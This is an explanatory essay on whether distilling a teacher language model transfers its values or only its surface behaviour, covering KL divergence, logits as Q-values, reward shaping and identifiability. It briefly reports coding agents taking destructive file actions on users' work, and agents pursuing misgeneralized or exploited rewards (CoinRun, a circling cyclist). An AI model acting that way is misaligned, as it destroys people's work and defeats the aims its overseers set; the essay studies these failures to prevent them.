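# Does Copying a Stronger Model's Implicit Values Transfer Its Alignment or Only Its Surface Behaviour?

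## What can one model copy from another?

Distillation is the practice of training one AI model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. Developers mostly use it to give a smaller, cheaper model much of a large language model's ability. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, list other uses, such as merging several specialist models or teaching a model to work without extra context in its prompt. Developers would usually like the student to acquire the teacher's good conduct as well as its ability. Whether it does depends on which of several things the student copies.

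Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on their computer, to clean up a project folder. Some of the files contain edits the user made an hour ago, and the agent declines to delete them without permission. OpenAI's safety documentation for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex notes that an instruction like "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. OpenAI had also seen its Codex models attempt destructive actions more often when they encountered a user's own edits. During training, it therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, so this training addresses a common problem.

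A student of this agent could copy the refusal itself, producing similar words when it gets a similar request. It could copy the ranking of outcomes behind the refusal, which places a cluttered folder with the user's work intact above a tidy folder without it. Or it could copy a principle the teacher states, such as "do not destroy someone's work without asking". Students that copied any of these would behave identically on this folder, but they may behave differently if overwriting the files would wipe out the same edits, or if the user mentions a backup.

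### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, has a vocabulary for these differences. At each step an agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome, and stands for what the agent aims at. The state value, V, is the total reward the agent expects from a state onward. The action value, Q, is the total it expects after taking a particular action there. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later:

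V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)

Suppose freeing disk space has a reward of 1, losing a file the user needed has a reward of −10, and one deletion in five removes a needed file. Deleting immediately then has a Q of 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1. Asking first has no immediate reward, but the user says which files can go and the reward of 1 arrives a step later, so with γ = 0.9 asking has a Q of 0.9. V is 0.9 for an agent that always asks and −0.05 for one that tosses a coin between the two actions, so V depends on how the agent will behave as well as on its rewards.

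Text generation fits the same scheme. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action as the next token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The next state is the old text with the new token added to the end. The policy is the model's next-token probabilities, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Work on language models commonly sets γ to 1, as *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) does, so that a reward at the end of a long answer counts in full at its first token. For an agent with tools, the state must also include what the tools return, such as the folder listing.

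### From sampled text to stated aims

Text is the easiest thing to transfer. The student trains on responses the teacher wrote, and the training loss (the number that training reduces) compares the student's prediction at each position with the teacher's token. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.8, the loss there is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. This works even when a developer can see only the teacher's answers. But the loss doesn't distinguish a decision from a habit of style. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) examined places in mathematical solutions where the student confidently predicted a continuation that differed from the teacher's text. Many of them involved whitespace, line breaks, digits and typesetting symbols. A refusal also mixes decisions with style, since one or two tokens may determine whether the model asks first, while the polite phrasing around them takes up thirty.

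If the developer has access to the teacher's next-token probabilities, the student can learn from those instead. They include the probabilities of likely alternatives that the teacher did not write. The loss compares the two models' whole distributions, usually by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This signal is much richer, but it is easy to overestimate how much of it the student learns. For *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models and included a control in which the "teacher" gave every answer the same probability, and so provided no information about which was correct. The largest improvements in accuracy and loss frequently came from this control. When students did come to resemble real teachers by more than a small margin,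 agreement often rose more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers. The language models in these experiments were tiny and trained on Shakespeare, so the result may not carry over to large models, but it does show that a better student score is poor evidence of successful copying.

A third possibility is to copy the teacher's values. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) compared this with copying choices, using teachers that played Atari games by computing a Q value for every available action. One group of students learned to predict the teacher's best action, another to reproduce its Q values using a squared-error loss, and a third to match probabilities computed from the Q values. On Breakout, the students that copied Q values reached 34% of the teacher's score, compared with 78% for copying the best action and 95% for matching probabilities.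 Copying Q values came last on all four games in the comparison. This happens because the best action's Q value is often only slightly higher than the next best's, and a squared error gives small differences little weight. A student can therefore match the teacher's Q values closely and still rank the actions incorrectly.

Researchers can infer an implicit reward from a language model's probabilities, usually by comparing them with those of an earlier version of the model. Kwon and colleagues instead compute the teacher's value function, V. Their student learns from pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as better, and for each token it also receives the resulting change in the teacher's V. The loss compares how much more probable the student makes the better response with how much more V rises over that response than over the other. When the difference in V is large, the student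 has to make the better response much more probable to get a low loss. This method transfers the teacher's estimate of how much better one response is than another, but none of the teacher's own wording.

The last candidate is an explicit statement of aims, and what the loss compares depends on how the developer uses it. If the student is trained on the statement as ordinary text, the loss again compares tokens one by one, and the student may learn only to recite it. Song and Zheng describe an alternative called ROPD, which derives a list of criteria for each prompt from the differences between teacher and student answers, then rewards the student when its response meets them. They also describe self-distillation, in which a copy of the student is given extra information, such as a worked solution, and acts as the teacher for the version without it. A written principle could serve as this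 extra information. The loss would then compare the model's probabilities with and without the principle in its context.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction affects which mistakes cost the student most. Write T(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and S(v) for the student's:

forward KL = sum over v of T(v) × ln(T(v) / S(v))

reverse KL = sum over v of S(v) × ln(S(v) / T(v))

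Suppose the next token is either "Ask" or "Delete". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the student gives them 0.80 and 0.20. Forward KL is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.20), or 0.18. Reverse KL is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.99) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.01), or 0.43. Reverse KL is more than twice as large because it penalizes the student more heavily for putting a fifth of its probability on "Delete", which the teacher almost never chooses.

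If the two models are swapped, so that the teacher deletes a fifth of the time and the student almost never does, the figures also swap, to 0.43 for forward KL and 0.18 for reverse. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student that drops an option the teacher uses, so researchers call it mode-covering. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that reverse KL heavily penalizes a student that does what the teacher would not, and largely ignores teacher options that the student never visits. Researchers call this mode-seeking. Reverse KL looks like the natural choice for copying a prohibition, and forward KL for copying a rare but important exception to one.

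### Whose text the student learns from

A separate choice is whether the loss compares the models at states the teacher reaches or at states the student reaches. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text and the student learns from it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores each token. On-policy distillation is used because a student writing on its own makes mistakes, which lead it to states that the teacher's text doesn't cover. Song and Zheng trace this problem to older research on imitation, which found that if a student errs at a small rate ε on the teacher's states, its total extra error over T steps can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to εT².

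On-policy distillation can be interpreted as reinforcement learning that rewards the student for resembling the teacher. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common version, which scores only the token the student wrote, acts like a reward of ln(T/S) on that token. In the first example above, a student that writes "Delete" gets ln(0.01/0.20), about −3.0, and one that writes "Ask" gets about 0.21. Averaged over the student's choices, the reward is −0.43, which is the negative of the reverse KL. Lin and colleagues point out that the reward's sign depends only on which model gives the token a higher probability, so it can penalize steps in a correct solution.

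The benefit of training a student on its own text is less clear than the method's popularity suggests. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied the source of the text and the direction of KL separately, with teachers of 8 billion parameters and students of 1 billion. Across medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Depending on the other settings, accuracy ranged from 71% to 73% with forward KL and from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. On a harder version of the arithmetic task, however, using the student's own text raised accuracy by 10 to 15%.

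One of their side experiments is more relevant to values, although it measured language. They instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish and counted how often the trained student answered in Spanish. The student mostly stayed with English when it was trained on its own text with reverse KL, but switched almost entirely to Spanish under every other combination of text and loss. They guess that once the student had begun in English, the teacher also gave a high probability to continuing in English, so the loss had little to correct. If so, a teacher's caution could be lost in the same way whenever the student's text has already passed the point where the teacher would have stopped to ask. Approximating the loss can add to this problem. In its training runs, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compared the models only on the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position,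 which would leave out a refusal that the student is very unlikely to produce.

### A working test of intent

None of these losses measures intent, meaning what a model's choices aim at. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to infer it from behaviour. They say an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to bring the outcome about. To test for intent, one guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They told GPT-4 that the user might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin, so getting help to the user was one aim of its original answer.

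A teacher and a student that act alike in training share an intent only if they also act alike when the available means and the circumstances change. A teacher that protects the user's work should ask before overwriting or deleting the edited files, and should go ahead once the user confirms a backup and gives permission. A student that has copied only the refusal to delete might overwrite the files without asking, and might still refuse to delete them after the user has given permission. Its surface behaviour, meaning its behaviour in situations like its training data, could still match the teacher's perfectly.

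A change of wording in this test can alter more than the outcome it was meant to fix. Ward and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user claimed to know how to make it already. The extra sentence probably made the request look worse, but a naive reading of their definition implies that GPT-4 had been aiming to teach the user. Incompetence can also be mistaken for a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) separates agents that capably pursue the wrong goal from agents that break down, such as one that got stuck and pursued nothing coherent when its view was turned upside down. A small student may overwrite a file because it does not realise that this destroys the edits, so a tester should check that it understands the command before drawing conclusions about its aims. Passing the test on a few changes also leaves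 open what would happen on others, because the test states only a necessary condition.

Measuring agreement on more examples of the ordinary kind can fail to show which goal a model has learned. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent played well. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. "Get the coin" and "go right" had required the same actions in every training level, so no score on those levels could have distinguished the two goals. According to *CoinRun* (2023), this happens in general when the agent's policy maximises both the intended reward and some other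 reward in the training environments, but only the other reward in the new environments.

Distillation has the same gap. Its loss is averaged over the training states, so two students that give identical probabilities in those states get the same loss, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. More data of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of how closely a student matches its teacher in those states, but it doesn't distinguish the two students. Which rule a student learns depends on which is easier to learn, and that can be hard to predict. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

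Agreement in training is still some evidence of agreement in new situations, especially when the training is varied. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in new levels. A few episodes with overwriting and backups might help the file-deleting student as much. But the developer has to know which coincidence to break, which is why *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the choice of training situations as much a part of the objective as the loss function. Copying values doesn't automatically solve this problem, because the loss compares the student's V with the teacher's only on prefixes in the training data, and matching on all of them doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere.

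## How is a value function read out of a language model?

A language model outputs next-token probabilities, not rewards, so a developer who wants to copy a teacher's values first has to infer Q and V from those probabilities or from the raw scores behind them. One method compares the model with an earlier version of itself and treats the difference as a sign of what training rewarded. Another uses only the finished model and treats its raw scores as Q-values. Both methods have a sound mathematical basis, but they can yield different aims for the same model, and the raw scores don't determine V.

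### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn a high reward while staying close to its reference model, the version from before that training. The model then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the trained model's policy, π_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The divergence is the reverse KL described earlier, with the reference model in the teacher's place. Rearranging the logarithms turns the same quantity into

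β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula x is the prompt, y is a response, r is its reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π* itself. Taking logarithms of π* gives

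β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β ln Z(x)

Anyone who has both models and knows β can compute the left-hand side. It equals the reward minus an amount that is the same for every response to the prompt.

Suppose the coding agent can answer "clean the folder" with one of three tokens, "Ask", "Delete" or "Skip", each of which ends the response. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives 0.815, 0.221 and 0.100, which add up to a Z of 1.136. Dividing by Z gives the trained model's probabilities, 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09. The log-ratios are 0.87, −1.13 and −0.13. Each equals the token's reward minus ln Z, which is 0.13.

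The constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The log-ratio for "Ask" is 2.00 higher than for "Delete", which matches the difference in their rewards. But the sign of a single log-ratio means little. "Skip", for example, has a negative log-ratio even though its reward is 0.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this cancellation to train models on human preferences without building a separate reward model. Their data are pairs of responses, each marked with the one a person preferred. They assume that the probability of preferring a response is a logistic function of its lead in reward over the other, so a lead of 2.00 means people choose "Ask" over "Delete" 88% of the time. They then replace the lead in reward with the lead in log-ratio and train the language model directly to predict the preferences. They also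 prove that this replacement loses nothing, because for any reward that fits such preferences, some model's log-ratios match it up to a constant for each prompt.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues extended the result to single tokens. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so each token gets part of the credit. They tested this on a summary of a Reddit post about an entry-level job offer of $38,000, changing the summary so that the offer was $250,000 and the job was a management position. The per-token scores picked out both errors and barely changed for the rest of the summary. This is encouraging, but the paper gives only a few such examples.

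### Treating logits as Q-values

Just before it produces probabilities, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum. The same formula appears in a branch of reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for its results. There, the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / sum over all actions b of exp(Q(s, b)/β)

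V(s) = β ln(sum over all actions b of exp(Q(s, b)/β))

These are called soft Q-values and soft V. Soft V is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values, and it is a little above the largest one when one action is clearly best. Combining the two lines gives β ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so an action's log-probability measures how far its Q is below V.

Since the formulas match, one can simply declare that the logits, multiplied by β, are the Q-values. A reward for each token then follows from the earlier formula for Q, known as the Bellman equation. With no discounting, it rearranges to

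r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

where s′ is the next state. This is the inverse soft Bellman equation.

Suppose the trained agent's logits for "Ask", "Delete" and "Skip" are 2.10, 0.79 and 0.00. Softmax turns them into 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09, the same probabilities as before, and V is ln(8.17 + 2.20 + 1.00), or 2.43. If each token ends the response, there is no future value to subtract, so the rewards equal the logits.

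These rewards rank the actions differently from the log-ratios. The logits put deleting the files 0.79 above leaving the folder alone, while the log-ratios correctly put it 1.00 below. Training made "Delete" much less likely, but the reference model had favoured it so heavily that it is still more probable than "Skip". The logits therefore reflect both what training rewarded and how likely each action was beforehand. *From r to Q* accounts for the reference model's probabilities by including β ln π_ref in the Bellman equation. Subtracting that term from the three logits gives 3.30, 1.30 and 2.30, which are the true rewards with 2.30 added to each.

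*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim for the version without a reference model. It argues that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward function, which it calls the endogenous reward, and that the model's logits are "not just arbitrary scores". The paper tests this on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. Using rewards read from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the correct choice 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-built reward models and 64.6% for the best method that prompted the same Qwen model to act as a judge. The endogenous reward's accuracy was 91% on safety questions but only 53% on code, where guessing would give 50%. Reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward also raised a mathematics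 model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8.

These are good results for a method that needs no training, but they don't show that individual logits are Q-values. Adding up the endogenous reward over a whole response makes the intermediate V terms cancel and leaves

total reward = β ln π(response | prompt) + V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for both responses, so the method picks the response to which the model assigns the higher probability. An instruction-tuned model presumably assigns higher probability to good answers than to bad ones, whether or not its logits are related to future reward.

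Searching for the most probable response gives a similar test. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues used a model trained by direct preference optimisation, for which their theory equates probability with value. The model summarised Reddit posts while the search tracked several promising continuations at once. Tracking five raised the rate at which its summaries beat human-preferred ones by 10 to 15%, but tracking more made them worse and much longer. Probability was therefore a useful guide to quality only when the search was modest.

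### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the tokens of example responses, looks like plain imitation. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. They start with inverse Q-learning, a method that searches for the Q-values that best explain the expert. For text with no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward, it maximises the expert's average of

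(sum over steps of Q(s, a) − V(s′)) − V(s₀)

where s₀ is the prompt. The terms in the sum are the token rewards from the inverse soft Bellman equation. The proof adds and subtracts V(s) at each step. The terms Q(s, a) − V(s) are the log-probabilities of the expert's tokens, if β is 1. The remaining differences, V(s) − V(s′), cancel between neighbouring steps and leave only V(s₀) minus the value at the end of the text, which is zero. V(s₀) then cancels with the last term of the objective, and what remains is the log-probability of the expert's response. Fine-tuning maximises exactly that.

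To check this with the three-token example, suppose "Ask" now needs one more token to complete the response. If the three possible next tokens have logits of −0.5, −1 and −2, V after "Ask" is 0.10, so the reward for "Ask" is 2.10 − 0.10 = 2.00. If the expert then chooses the token with logit −0.5, its reward is −0.50, because the text ends there and there is no later V to subtract. The total reward is 1.50, and subtracting the V of 2.43 at the prompt leaves −0.93. The model's probability for the two tokens together is 0.72 × 0.55, or 0.39, whose logarithm is also −0.93.

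So a fine-tuned model does solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem. But the proof works because every V cancels, so any V satisfies the objective equally well. The claim in *Generalist Reward Models* has the same limitation. Its central proposition correctly states that the logits are a solution to the inverse problem, but adding any constant to the logits in each state gives another solution.

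*Beyond Imitation* also contains a theorem that bounds the error in the inferred reward by the error in the policy. The theorem assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, meaning one that curves enough to give a single best reward. It doesn't cover the reward that ordinary fine-tuning leaves in the logits, because the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without such a penalty.

### The missing offset

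Adding a constant c to every logit in a state multiplies each exponential and their sum by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same, but V increases by βc. In all three rows below, the probabilities of "Ask", "Delete" and "Skip" are 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09.

| Offset | Ask | Delete | Skip | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.10 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 2.43 |
| Average logit set to zero | 1.14 | −0.17 | −0.96 | 1.47 |
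| V set to zero | −0.33 | −1.64 | −2.43 | 0.00 |

Under the original rewards and the penalty for leaving the reference model, the agent's true V at this point is 0.13, which matches none of them. Next-token training can't correct this, because its loss depends only on probabilities. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves that shifting all the logits by the same amount leaves the usual loss unchanged and produces no corrective gradient, so a developer watching the loss would not notice the shift. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues encountered the problem in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) when they used a language model's logits as initial Q-values. They warn that the differences between logits may be right while V is "arbitrarily inaccurate".

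The error also affects the rewards for single tokens. In the two-token example, adding 3 to every logit in the state after "Ask" raises V there from 0.10 to 3.10 and lowers the reward for "Ask" from 2.00 to −1.00. "Ask" now has a lower reward than either alternative, even though the agent chooses it exactly as often as before. The reward for the next token rises by 3, so the complete response still totals 1.50. An offset therefore does not affect comparisons between complete responses to one prompt, but it can reverse a judgement about a single token or an unfinished response. Offsets are only one of the ways different rewards can fit the same policy.

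Li and colleagues acknowledge in *Generalist Reward Models* that no one can recover the true reward even with full knowledge of the expert's policy, so they prove a guarantee only for choosing between complete responses. The error in the predicted preference probabilities is at most β × H × ε / 2, where H is the response's length in tokens and ε is the largest gap between the model's log-probability and the expert's for any token in any context. With β at 1 and a response of 500 tokens, this bound is under 100% only if ε is below 0.004, so the theorem guarantees very little about responses of ordinary length.

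V is unlikely to pick up useful information by accident during training because of how developers handle logits. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) describes how logits can drift to very negative values late in training and destabilise it. A common remedy, which Google used for its PaLM model, is the z-loss, a small penalty on the squared logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. With β at 1, that logarithm is V, so the z-loss pushes V towards zero in every state, whether the response is going well or badly. If V were zero in every state, each token's reward would be just its log-probability, and the logits would add no information to the probabilities.

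*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to adjust the output layer after each training step so that the average logit is always zero. V is then higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so it measures confidence, which can be high even when a conversation is going badly.

Some direct evidence suggests that V read from logits is unhelpful. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models, inferred rewards from them and used those rewards for further training. Including the V terms lowered win rates by 2 to 9 percentage points, on all four models and all three tests that measured win rates. In theory these terms shouldn't change the average direction of training, so they probably added noise. Leaving out a reference model did more harm. It lowered win rates by 10 to 20 points and usually made the model worse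 than before the extra training. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without a reference to subtract, the model could raise its total reward by writing less.

Other training methods do determine V. Wulfmeier and colleagues add a term to the ordinary loss:

loss = −ln π(a | s) + λ × (V(s) + ln π(a | s) − γV(s′))²

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. The expression in brackets is the token's implied reward, so a positive λ ties each state's V to the next one's, and the method fixes V at zero where the text ends. This settles the offset, but it does so by favouring small rewards, and a different penalty could pick a different V for the same behaviour. *ShiQ* (2025) instead starts from a known reward and trains the logits to satisfy the Bellman equation for it. In a model trained that way, V would have its intended meaning, although a developer who already has the reward has less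 need to infer it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that predict whether the model's answer will be correct, and doesn't use logits.

### Optimality, β and the reference model

Reading a reward from a model assumes that the model is optimal for that reward. *From r to Q* shows that every language model is the optimal soft policy for *some* reward, but that reward may not be the one its developers trained it on, or the one that explains its good conduct. If training had stopped early, with the agent's probabilities at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, "Ask" would lead "Delete" by only 0.92 in log-ratio instead of 2.00. We could not tell from this smaller gap whether training was incomplete or the agent had a weaker preference for asking.

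For a model trained only to predict text, the assumption is harder to accept, because the "expert" is everyone who wrote the training data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good text predictor should capture it, but no one wants a model to assert it half the time. Reading the model's logits as values would give the misconception a higher value because many people believe it. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build on the endogenous reward and make the same criticism, that it measures how likely a reasoning step is rather than whether the step is sound. Even a reward that is accurate on familiar prompts may rank unfamiliar responses poorly, a weakness that *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) investigates.

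The token-by-token equations also assume that choosing a token determines the next state. This holds for plain text, but not for an agent whose command might return any of several results. The developer would then have to average V over all the possible results, including ones that never occurred.

β matters because it sets the scale. If the true value is 1 and a developer assumes 0.1, the agent's preference for "Ask" over "Delete" shrinks from 2.00 to 0.20. The ranking survives, but it may not survive being combined with anything else. Add a reward of 1 for clearing the folder immediately, and the agent with the correct β still asks, while a student trained on the misread values would do better to delete. A model trained only to predict text has no β to discover, so the developer has to choose one.

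The choice of reference model determines which of the teacher's aims appear in the log-ratio. When the original reference model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the preferred responses. That is reasonable for training on preferences, but a substitute can hide the aims a developer wants to copy. Suppose the agent had already learned some caution from example conversations, and the developer uses that intermediate version as the reference. If it gave "Ask", "Delete" and "Skip" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lead of "Ask" over "Delete" in the log-ratio would fall from 2.00 to 0.61. The teacher is as cautious as before, but the log-ratio now omits most of that caution because the reference model shares it. A student trained on the log-ratio alone would learn little of it.

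## How much of a teacher's goal does its behaviour reveal?

A developer can misread a teacher's values by guessing β wrongly, choosing a poor reference model or treating a half-trained teacher as optimal. Even without these mistakes, many different rewards would produce exactly the same behaviour in a fixed environment. This is true even if the teacher is the optimal soft policy for its reward and the developer knows its exact probabilities in every state. The reward is therefore not identifiable from the policy, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it.

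Researchers have worked out exactly which rewards lead to the same policy. Their results also show what a student could learn from a teacher's V but not from the teacher's choices.

### Potential shaping

The main result comes from work on speeding up learning with bonus rewards. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a cyclist on a line of positions leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To help the cyclist learn, a designer might add 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so a cyclist who goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip. With no discounting, the cyclist can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling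 towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point.

The cyclist goes to the goal again if each move back costs an extra 3. More generally, a designer can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to each step's reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the agent leaves and s′ is the one it enters. This is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it never changes which policies are best. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

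The bonus works like a loan. The agent receives γΦ(s′) on entering a state and repays Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, by which time discounting has reduced the repayment to γΦ(s′) as well. Over an episode that starts in s₀, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, so after T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes if the task ends, because the designer sets Φ to zero in the final state, and also if the task goes on forever, because γᵀ shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

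The terms cancel in the same way from any later state. Shaping lowers V(s) and Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every policy, so the difference between them doesn't change. A soft policy's probabilities depend only on that difference, so they don't change either.

But V can change completely. If the designer sets Φ equal to V, the new V is zero in every state, and the agent behaves exactly as before. When the model only generates text, the chosen token determines the next state, so each step's new reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s), or Q(s, a) − V(s). For a soft policy, this equals β times the log-probability of the action. A language model's log-probabilities, multiplied by β, are therefore always one of the rewards that fit its behaviour, and they belong to the same shaping-equivalence class as the teacher's actual reward.

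Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the best policy are potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. In a single known environment, other changes can preserve it too.

### One reward for every choice of V

For soft policies in a fixed environment, the complete answer comes from Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They combine two equations from the previous section, β ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) and the Bellman equation, to get

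f(s, a) = β ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(s′)

where f is the reward. (Cao and colleagues write λ for β.) Their Theorem 1 takes any policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with any function v at all. It states that exactly one reward has π as its optimal soft policy and v as its value function, and that the formula gives this reward.

Rearranging the equations shows that no other reward could work. The harder step is to show that an arbitrary v is the value function for the reward it produces. Let g(s) be the amount by which the true V for that reward exceeds v(s), divided by β. In the state where g is lowest, the equations imply that g is at least γ times a weighted average of g over the possible next states. That average can't be below the minimum, so the minimum is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the minimum must be zero or more. A similar argument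 at the state where g is highest shows that the maximum is zero or less, so g is zero everywhere.

This proof works only when γ is below 1, but work on language models commonly sets γ to 1. Cao and colleagues cover that case for tasks with a fixed time limit by working backwards from the end. In that setting, v can take any values before the end but must match the known value of the final state.

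In a small example, γ and β both equal 1. From Start, an agent can "check", which leads to the state Checked, or "skip", which leads to Unchecked. Both states then lead to End, where the value is zero. Reward A gives 1 for reaching End from Checked, while reward B gives 1 for checking. The coding agent would aim to finish the job with the user's files checked under reward A, but only to perform a check under reward B.

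Under A, checking earns nothing immediately, but V(Checked) is 1, so the Q-value of "check" is 1. Under B, checking earns 1 immediately and V(Checked) is 0, so the Q-value is also 1. Skipping has a Q-value of 0 in both cases. Under either reward, V(Start) is therefore ln(e + 1), or 1.31, and the probability of checking is e/(e + 1), or 0.731, so no amount of watching the agent in this environment would reveal which reward it has.

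If V is also known, the formula recovers the reward. The log-probability of "check" is −0.31, so its reward is −0.31 + 1.31 − 1 = 0 with A's values and −0.31 + 1.31 − 0 = 1 with B's. The agent has only one option in Checked, so the log-probability there is zero. V is also zero after finishing, whichever values are used, so the reward for finishing from Checked is V(Checked). The table adds two more choices of V that fit the same behaviour.

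| Choice of V | V(Start) | V(Checked) | Reward for "check" | Reward for "skip" | Reward for finishing from Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True V under A | 1.31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True V under B | 1.31 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 |
| Arbitrary | 1.31 | −5 | 6 | 0 | −5 |

The agent in the bottom row gains a large reward for checking, then loses most of it for having checked. It still checks 73.1% of the time. All four rewards differ only by potential shaping. For example, setting Φ to 1 at Checked and 0 elsewhere turns A into B.

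Counting the unknowns gives the same result. There are four rewards, one for each move, and the behaviour provides one number, 0.731. That leaves three free numbers, the values of Start, Checked and Unchecked. In general, n states with k actions each have n × k rewards. The policy provides n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state, V.

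For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the probabilities at each point in a text therefore give 99,999 of the 100,000 numbers needed. The missing number determines how much of the teacher's preference for a token comes from the token itself and how much from what the token leads to. In the example, it determines whether the teacher values the check itself or the checked files.

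This is a good argument for copying V, if a developer can get the true one. The policy and the true V together determine the reward exactly, which the policy alone cannot do. But a V computed from the policy adds no information about the reward. For instance, setting the average logit to zero only picks one member of the shaping-equivalence class by convention.

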